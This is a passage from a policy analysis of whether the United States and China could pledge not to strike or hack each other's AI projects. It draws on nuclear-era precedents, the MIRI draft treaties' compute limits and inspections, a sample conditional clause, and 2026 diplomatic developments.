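Besides the agreement between India and Pakistan, there are broader rules that protect nuclear sites everywhere. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking a nuclear power station, even one that is a military objective, if the attack could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. A station can lose this protection if its electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The article does not cover enrichment plants or research reactors. IAEA member states tried to go further with resolutions, including ones in 1985 and 1990, that condemned armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of international law.

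Attacks on nuclear sites continued. About four months after the 1990 resolution, American aircraft bombed research reactors in Iraq. Russia, a party to the protocol, attacked and occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2022. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

These promises failed partly because protection depends on what a site is for, and the attacker is the first to judge that. Mehmood warns that a state at war may exaggerate the military value of a power station. An attacker can also deny that an enrichment plant is peaceful. The India–Pakistan agreement avoids this dispute by covering both civilian and military sites. Most frontier AI models have both civilian and military uses, so a pledge that protected only peaceful projects would probably fail when states needed it most.

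The risk of retaliation also matters, since Iraq and Iran could not bomb American reactors in return, whereas India and Pakistan can each strike the other's. But this risk does not explain everything, because Russia also has nuclear power stations within reach of Ukrainian drones. India and Pakistan have fought only limited wars since 1988, so nobody knows whether their agreement would hold in a war that threatened either country's survival.

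### The argument against signing anything

The R Street Institute supports talks with China but opposes signed limits on AI, basing its case on two treaties it considers failures. The first is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and began building without limits, after the others had spent years planning their fleets around the treaty. The second is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programs in history.

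R Street blames both failures on the difficulty of checking compliance and the mild consequences of breaking the agreement. That explanation fits the biological weapons case better than the naval one, because Japan left the naval treaty openly, and R Street's own complaint that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage implies that states could at least measure ships.

The naval example also shows the risk of limiting what countries can build, but a non-sabotage pledge contains no such limits. A country that kept the pledge for ten years could have as many chips and models as if it had never signed. If its rival then withdrew, the country might need months or years to regain hidden access to foreign networks, but it would not have to rebuild its AI industry. A notice period, like the six months in the ABM Treaty, would give both sides time to strengthen their defenses. R Street does not object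 to voluntary norms that leave American progress unconstrained, so a declared promise not to sabotage might even be compatible with its argument.

The biological weapons example is harder to answer. A ban on missile strikes is easier to check than a limit on building, because a state cannot hide a strike the way the Soviet Union hid its laboratories. But a state that kept a promise not to hack its rival could suffer repeated covert sabotage without knowing it, much as countries that kept the Biological Weapons Convention did not know what the Soviet Union was doing. Its one advantage is that it could search its own machines for evidence without anyone's permission. R Street's warning therefore has considerable force against a promise not to hack, but little against one not to launch strikes.

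| Promise | How a breach would come to light | Record | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, 1988 | Bomb damage at a listed site | No known deliberate attack; a probable accidental hit near a nuclear site in 2025 | A ban on striking listed data centers |
| US–Soviet satellites, 1972 | Failure or jamming of a satellite | No known destruction; disputed jamming and laser use | A ban on tampering with monitoring equipment |
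| Obama–Xi, 2015 | Investigation of a hacked company | Fewer detected intrusions at first; US accusations of renewed theft by 2018 | A ban on secretly hacking AI projects |
| US anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Debris visible on radar | 37 countries by late 2023, but not Russia, China or India | A one-sided promise not to launch strikes |
| Additional Protocol I and IAEA resolutions | Bomb damage, followed by a dispute over the site's purpose | Attacks in Iraq, Ukraine and Iran | A worldwide rule protecting only peaceful AI |

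## Could the promise depend on a rival's limits on AI development?

India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites, whatever went on inside them. The United States and China could instead each promise not to sabotage the other's AI projects as long as the other stayed within agreed limits. This would reassure a state that kept to the limits as much as an unconditional pledge would. But a state would lose its protection if it raced past them, so the threat of sabotage would still discourage racing.

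In the earlier model, a leader chooses between racing and careful development. A nervous rival that attacks 80 percent of racing projects and 70 percent of careful ones does not deter the leader from racing. If a conditional pledge cut attacks on careful projects to 10 percent, while attacks on racing projects stayed at 80 percent, the leader would do better to develop carefully. But this works only if both governments can tell which projects are within the limits.

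### The American nuclear assurance of 2010

The closest model is a promise about nuclear weapons. In its April 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration said that the United States would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries that had none, provided they belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and were "in compliance with their nuclear non-proliferation obligations". According to Collina's *U.S. Nuclear Review Shifts Threat Focus*, this covered the vast majority of countries. A 1978 version of the promise had made an exception for allies of a nuclear power, generally the Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe, whereas the 2010 version made a country's protection depend on its own conduct.

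President Obama presented the condition as a form of pressure. BASIC's *Iran Update* quotes him saying that nations failing to meet their obligations would "find themselves more isolated".

The review did not specify who would judge compliance. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) notes that long-standing US policy left that judgment to individual states, so Washington would decide when its own promise applied. It already made such judgments in a State Department report. Hudson Institute's *Nuclear Testing and the Noncompliance Report* describes that report as the official US position, cleared by many agencies, on which countries are keeping their arms control commitments.

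Defense Secretary Robert Gates told reporters that the review would "essentially carve out States like Iran" and that all options were on the table for them. Iran's UN ambassador quoted these remarks in a letter of protest, reproduced by Human Rights Voices, and called them "tantamount to nuclear blackmail". The review said that leaving some countries out did not make the United States more willing to use nuclear weapons against them. But Iran paid more attention to the exception than to that explanation, and a government that lost its protection under an AI pledge would probably do the same.

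Other critics thought the exceptions weakened the assurance even for countries that complied. The United States reserved the right to change the assurance if biological weapons became more dangerous. Kimball and Thielmann argued in *Obama's NPR* that this undermined the review's political effect. Senator Lamar Alexander, by contrast, preferred the ambiguity of the old policy. The Arms Control Association notes that the Trump administration's 2018 review repeated the 2010 assurance but also reserved the right to adjust it in response to other non-nuclear threats, which the association said diluted it. If an AI pledge similarly let a state withdraw protection when AI became more dangerous, it would offer little assurance, since both governments expect AI to become much more powerful.

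It is hard to say how much the 2010 assurance achieved. In *After the Nuclear Posture Review*, Sagan (2011) concluded from foreign governments' responses that the review had influenced them for the better. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, but years of sanctions probably mattered more than the assurance. The assurance also covered only nuclear weapons, so the conventional bombing of Iran in 2025 would not have broken it even if Iran had been complying fully. It may not last, since the Pentagon was conducting a closely held review of nuclear strategy, according to *Trump’s Nuclear Review* (Edelman, Creedon and colleagues, 2026).

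The 2010 assurance was also one-sided, because a nuclear power made it to countries without nuclear weapons and the condition applied only to those countries. With AI, the United States and China would both have to accept limits, and each could retaliate if the other invented a violation. Self-serving interpretations of the condition would therefore be riskier for both.

### What the MIRI drafts would allow

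*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 paper by researchers at MIRI, sets out much more detailed conditions. A similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both drafts are meant to prevent superintelligence, and they protect compliant AI projects only indirectly, by letting a state complain if another misuses its power to attack.

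Both set the same limits on training.

| Compute used in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance and accept monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from approved exceptions |

For further training of existing models, the cap is 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the 10²⁴ cap for new models, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. A country that complied would have to stop frontier training.

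The drafts would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared site. It would also submit a register of these clusters and update it every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a smaller, undeclared cluster could not easily break the main limit. Inspectors could check what the chips were doing with cameras and power measurements, or rerun declared work elsewhere and compare the results. If they suspected a secret site, they could demand entry within 24 hours.

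The drafts differ on who approves inspections. MIRI's agreement has a council that initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so either could veto an inspection of its own secret site. The book's treaty has a 15-member council that can approve inspections by majority vote. Majority voting would make inspections harder to block, but also harder for Washington and Beijing to accept.

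Both drafts allow "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the limits, or is about to. A party could hack the project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. The target could be another party, a country that never joined, or one that had left. Leaving would require giving 12 months' notice and removing or disabling all large chip clusters.

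The drafts treat such actions as a last resort. Except in an emergency, a state would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the state would have to publish the attack's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. The other parties, including the target if it had joined, would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack only afterwards. Under MIRI's agreement, an attacker that sat on the council could block a finding against itself.

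The drafts would make force a legitimate way to enforce limits on AI. The drafters argue that the agreement needs the threat of force, and that stating the threat openly lets them restrict how states use force. Those restrictions would improve on an unwritten threat. But the drafts rely on a claim of self-defense that current law probably does not support, and the UN Charter overrides other treaties. A country that never joined would not have consented to the agreement's terms. It is also hard to believe that a nuclear-armed country would keep a promise not to retaliate after missiles had destroyed its data centers.

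### A sample clause

A conditional pledge between the United States and China could be less severe. It might read:

> Neither party will strike the other's frontier AI projects. Neither will sabotage a project by hacking or other means while its training runs stay within 10²⁷ FLOP, counting repeated work, or within a higher limit that both have approved. If a developer exceeds the limit, its government will stop the run and report it within three days. A party that suspects an unreported breach will notify the other and present at least two independent kinds of evidence. The other will acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and answer within five days. If they still disagree, a panel of two experts from each country and a chair from a third will inspect the project and decide within 14 days whether a breach occurred and how serious it was. For a minor breach, the panel may order closer monitoring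 and a smaller next run. For a serious one, it may order the developer to lock the model away, and the other party may impose sanctions. If the developer has not complied after 30 days, the other party may suspend its promise not to sabotage that project. The project regains full protection as soon as the panel confirms that the developer has complied.

The 36-hour and five-day deadlines come from the MIRI drafts. The limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is invented and is a thousand times higher than the limit in those drafts. The clause never permits strikes, because they are the act most likely to start a war. This weakens the threat, since a developer with excellent digital security might ignore the panel and accept sanctions. Suspension applies to a single project so that one company's misconduct does not expose a country's whole AI industry to sabotage.

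### A run slightly over the limit

Suppose a Chinese developer plans a run of 0.98 × 10²⁷ FLOP on chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s. The run would take about 115 days at half the chips' top speed. But hardware faults force the engineers to return to saved copies of the model and repeat 6 percent of the work. This raises the total to 1.04 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the run passes the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP four or five days before it ends. The engineers do not notice because they have counted only the useful work.

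Nine days after the run passes the limit, the United States sends a notice, based on an employee's tip and satellite images showing that the site stayed hot for nearly a week longer than planned. China checks the records and reports the excess on day 12, nine days late. The United States may suspect that China reported it only because it had been caught.

China has answered in time, but the two governments disagree about whether the mistake was innocent, so the case goes to the panel. The experts compare the developer's records with its saved copies and rerun parts of the training. If the extra computing only repeated earlier work, the model learned no more than it would have from a permitted run. The panel can call the breach minor, order closer monitoring and cut the developer's next run by 4 percent. The American promise stays in force throughout. If the records show that the developer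 kept training on new data after it knew it had passed the limit, the panel can order it to lock the model away. The United States may sabotage the project only if the developer then fails to comply for 30 days.

Late reporting should count against the developer, but less than hiding the breach. If the penalties were the same, a company that discovered its mistake on day four would have no reason to admit it.

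The MIRI drafts would also require China to report and halt such a run, but they would give China less protection from a hasty rival. The book's treaty assumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The United States would still have to show that an attack was necessary and proportionate, which would be difficult for a 4 percent excess in a run that had already ended, but it could attack before making that case.

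The sample clause has the opposite weakness, because it is slow. If the United States gives notice on day nine and every deadline runs to its end, the earliest lawful suspension is on day 58. A developer with a million H100-equivalents could reach the limit in 12 days, and 58 days later it would have used about six times the permitted compute. The clause therefore needs an emergency procedure for large violations. For example, if a run exceeded twice the limit, the panel might have three days to decide, and the 30-day wait would not apply.

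### Biased judges and outdated limits

Even with a panel, each government might trust only its own judgment. The chair would have the deciding vote in most disputes, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let one foreign expert settle a question it considers vital to its survival. But each government already judges the other alone and in secret, and the panel could improve on that without controlling them. If a state attacked before the panel ruled, or despite a ruling in its rival's favor, other countries could see that it had broken its promise. A numerical limit also leaves less room for dispute than the 2010 phrase about compliance with obligations, although the Chinese example shows that states must agree on how to count.

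Better algorithms create a harder problem. MIRI's agreement cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. To keep the same level of ability out of reach, the limit would have to fall at the same rate:

limit after t years = 10²⁷ ÷ 3ᵗ

After three years, the limit would fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The cluster size that inspectors had to track would shrink too, from 16 H100s to less than one. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If the limit stayed the same, the pledge would eventually protect the projects it was meant to discourage.

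The draft agreement addresses this by restricting research on better algorithms and testing what permitted models can do. The head of its technical body could also change the limits immediately for up to 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. It would be less drastic to lower the limit on a published schedule and revise it after regular tests. Developers would need time to adjust, because a sudden cut could turn a lawful training run into a violation halfway through. A schedule would work for gradual progress but not for a secret breakthrough. The pledge would also need a separate, lower limit for post-training, as in the MIRI drafts.

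### Inspection reveals where to strike

To show that it deserves protection, a state would have to give its rival much of the information needed for an attack. Under the MIRI drafts, each country's register would list the location, number and type of chips in every large cluster, and how they were connected. If the pledge collapsed, each side would still have the other's register. Moving chips into fewer sites would make them easier to monitor but also easier to destroy. MIRI's agreement presents this vulnerability as an advantage because it makes the threat to disable the chips more believable. Concentrating chips also goes against Mazarr's advice to hide, disperse and harden AI facilities.

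The best reply is that the largest data centers are already hard to hide. The MIRI researchers think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the register would mainly reveal smaller ones. Rivals have also exchanged such information before. Under START I, a 1991 treaty limiting nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates of their missile sites. But both had submarines at sea that the other could not easily find, so neither could use the list to disarm its rival. AI developers could hide copies of their model weights, but they have no similar way to protect their chips.

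Inspectors would also learn things that satellite images don't show, such as how the cooling is controlled or which machines hold the weights. Governments could limit this by letting a neutral agency keep the details to itself. Under the book's treaty, the agency would do this for declared training runs unless it found a violation, whereas under MIRI's agreement, Washington and Beijing would both receive everything the technical body learns. The sample clause would reveal less than either draft because the panel would visit only projects under suspicion. But without routine inspections, each government would have to rely on its spies to notice a breach, and one of the places they would most want to look is inside the rival's data centers.

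## Would the United States and China make this promise?

Neither government has said publicly whether it wants a non-sabotage pledge. Judging by their interests, China has more reason to want a ban on strikes and the United States a ban on hacking.

### What each side would gain and give up

China's forces would struggle to reach American data centers, and the United States has export controls as an alternative to hacking. If both countries pledged not to strike or hack each other's data centers, the United States would therefore mainly be giving up strikes in exchange for China giving up hacking. The United States would get the weaker guarantee, because hacks are harder to notice than strikes.

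The United States would also give up the option of disabling a Chinese project that suddenly came close to superintelligence. Officials who expect to stay ahead may not value that option much. According to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that American AI labs' technological lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. President Trump has said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA, but the pledge would not limit American companies.

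The promise would make China safer from preemption. The CNAS report and the bombing of data centers in Tehran have made that danger less hypothetical. But China would still face export controls. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) says the latest restrictions have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models. On December 4 a Foreign Ministry spokesman accused Washington of creating a "technological iron curtain".

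The controls are also changing what China has to protect. Alibaba says it is training its next model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. As China relies more on its own chips, it has more to lose from an attack on the factories that make them, and the draft pledge does not cover factories. If factories were added, the two countries would have to decide whether to include those in Taiwan, where American companies have most of their advanced AI chips made. Washington would want those factories protected, but Beijing claims the island as its own territory and would probably refuse to promise a foreign government anything about it.

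### If the American lead narrows

The American lead over China looks larger in chipmaking than in models. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmaking is probably many years behind. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University describes shock in Silicon Valley at how close Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came to the best American models (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

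A rough calculation suggests how a narrower lead would change each side's interest in a pledge. A state gains from a mutual pledge if

k × r × L > o × G

Here r is the chance that the rival would sabotage the state's projects without the pledge, L is the loss from such sabotage, and k is the share of these attacks that the pledge prevents. The chance that the state would want to sabotage the rival is o, and G is what it would gain by doing so, after allowing for retaliation. Suppose L is 60 and G is 30 for both countries. The country that is behind has more reason to sabotage the other because it fears domination.

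| | Chance of being sabotaged (r) | Chance of wanting to sabotage (o) | Share of attacks the pledge must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country far ahead | 30% | 10% | More than 17% |
| Country far behind | 10% | 30% | More than 150%, which is impossible |
| Either country, when they are level | 20% | 20% | More than 50% |

With these invented numbers, a country that is far behind would refuse even a pledge that its rival was certain to keep. It would sign only if the leading country also offered something else, such as looser chip controls. When the two countries are level, both gain from a pledge that prevents more than half of attacks. The Cold War fits this pattern, since the superpowers first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

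A narrowing lead could also make a pledge harder to reach. If Americans expected China to pull ahead and stay ahead, they would want to keep the option of sabotage, as a country far behind would. Governments also cannot count AI progress as they counted missiles, so each might believe it was the one falling behind, in which case both would refuse the pledge.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

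When Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, he and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, the first since a single meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

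On September 20, Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to warn each other of AI incidents. The discussion did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations. This arrangement puts economic officials in charge of the AI dialogue, whereas a non-sabotage pledge would mostly bind soldiers and spies.

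After Xi's visit to Washington that week, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits that would meet again by November. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. In mid-November the incident channel was still not working, and officials mostly contacted each other directly (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

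Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19 differ in scope. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then spoke only of major military operations. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff (2026), reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, without limiting this to military uses. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding on military AI will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

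None of the statements reported from the three summits mentions attacks on AI infrastructure. The rule Bessent described would at most require a person to approve such an attack. "Joint guardrails" is vague enough to include a non-sabotage pledge, but nothing Trump said suggests he meant one. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on November 27.

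### Signing with friends and not with rivals

Both countries turned down a weaker commitment earlier in the year. At a summit on military AI in Spain on February 5, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command, but the United States and China did not (The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*). The United States had endorsed a more modest text at an earlier summit in the series. A UN researcher who advised on the process said some countries were uneasy about more concrete policies, and the Dutch defense minister described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible rules but fear accepting tighter limits than their adversaries.

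Their refusal to sign the February declaration is only weak evidence about a non-sabotage pledge, because the declaration concerned how each country runs its own forces. Delegates also blamed the refusal on tension between the United States and Europe. What Bessent reported from Shenzhen resembles one of the declaration's principles, so the two countries may accept in private talks what they would not sign in a document drafted by others. China has not rejected all rules on military AI. In late November it issued a joint statement with the Netherlands supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

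On November 15 the United States and a group of friendly countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, a document about protecting AI infrastructure. The other signers were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow.

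The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), covers the "physical and digital systems and assets" behind AI supply chains, including energy and communications. It refers to harm from their "disruption, degradation, hostile control" or the exposure of their data. That description would include data centers, though the text does not use the term. The signers call protecting these systems a "shared endeavor" and plan working groups, including one on security and resilience. They do not promise to refrain from harming anyone else's infrastructure. Two signers, the United States and Israel, had reportedly bombed data centers in Tehran that spring.

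The declaration does not name China, but Beijing took it as directed against China. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said there should be "no drawing lines along ideological differences" in AI (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). A commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), called the signers an "exclusive small circle" and said that shutting China out would raise costs and slow innovation. Both complaints are about who belongs to the group, not about protecting AI infrastructure, so a promise that covered both countries' data centers would at least avoid this criticism.

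### Small steps that experts propose

Of the Chinese proposals, Xiao's comes closest to a non-sabotage pledge. She suggests that the two governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. She presents these as ways to prevent misuse by non-state actors, so they would not automatically bind either government's own hackers. But a government would be embarrassed to be caught carrying out a kind of attack it had publicly called unacceptable. If the protected categories included AI data centers, the lists could become a limited pledge not to hack them.

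Xiao would start with an easier step, naming emergency contacts in the agencies that would handle an AI incident. She notes that most people who understand frontier AI work in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. The contacts would help even without a pledge, because an official who is asked about a failed training run needs to know which engineer to call. She also advises against announcing new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. Washington did roughly that in November, when it tightened its chip rules days before the Shenzhen meeting.

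Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to build on the 2024 statement about human control of nuclear weapons by adding more detailed rules and inviting Russia, Britain and France to join. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would include protecting critical infrastructure in a short list of topics for the dialogue. These proposals show that the subject is open for discussion in Beijing, though Chinese experts do not set government policy.

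American experts disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to agree on red lines for AI-enabled hacking and the theft of models. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, think this is too much for the next phase. They want specialists to exchange methods of testing models and reducing risks, without asking either side for concessions. They also warn against repeating the 2024 Geneva meeting, where the talks drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

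In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did. Talks between them would show each side how seriously the other takes a danger, which might reduce each side's fear that its rival is racing without precautions. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably not possible now, and he would walk away if China offered safety measures only in return for looser chip controls.

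A promise not to launch strikes might fit his approach, because each country already has its own strong reason to avoid bombing a nuclear power. The two countries could announce it separately on the same day. A promise not to hack fits much less well, since a state that keeps it while its rival cheats loses. If American negotiators also refuse to discuss chip controls, they will have little to offer China for giving up hacking except the same promise.

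### Countries that host data centers

A country that hosts foreign data centers can be attacked over a dispute it has no part in. It would benefit from a pledge that, like the draft, covers AI projects wherever they are, but it would have no say in whether Washington and Beijing kept the promise. To address this, the two powers could make a separate promise to the hosts. The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone is a precedent. In a protocol to it, all five recognized nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons against countries in the zone. In return for a similar promise, host countries could agree to keep military computing out of protected sites and to help investigate suspicious failures.

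Many potential hosts are trying to stay on good terms with both sides. In August the State Department drafted a letter urging 35 countries to "choose deliberately" between the American and Chinese AI groupings, according to ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides in AI race* (2026). China's group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, has 37 members, including Russia, Malaysia and Indonesia. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Singapore and Australia signed the San Francisco Declaration and within days met Chinese leaders to discuss AI cooperation (The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*). Such countries could press both powers for a pledge or host the negotiations.

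The number of American sites abroad may also shrink. Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centers outside the United States, and announced penalties for those that tried. If he follows through, countries that would have hosted these centers will have less influence in Washington, though they will also have less to fear from America's enemies.

### Attackers outside the promise

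A pledge between the United States and China would not bind Iran, which has already hit American data centers, or Russia, whose hackers are among the most experienced. It would not bind allies either. If Israel sabotaged a Chinese AI project, Beijing might suspect American help even if there had been none. The draft forbids knowingly helping others, but it does not require either party to restrain its allies.

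The pledge would also change whom a victim should suspect. Suppose China would be behind 60 of every 100 serious hacks on American AI projects without the pledge, and other attackers behind 40. If the pledge stopped two-thirds of the Chinese attacks, 20 would remain, along with the 40 from other attackers. An American government that still blamed China automatically would then be wrong two times out of three. A third country that wanted the two powers to fight could exploit this habit by leaving false clues that pointed to China.

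The United States and China could invite other states to join, perhaps starting with Russia. Vladimir Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, although the three agreed only to keep discussing ways to reduce nuclear risks. Iran would be much harder to persuade, because American data centers in the Gulf are among the few valuable American targets it can reach.
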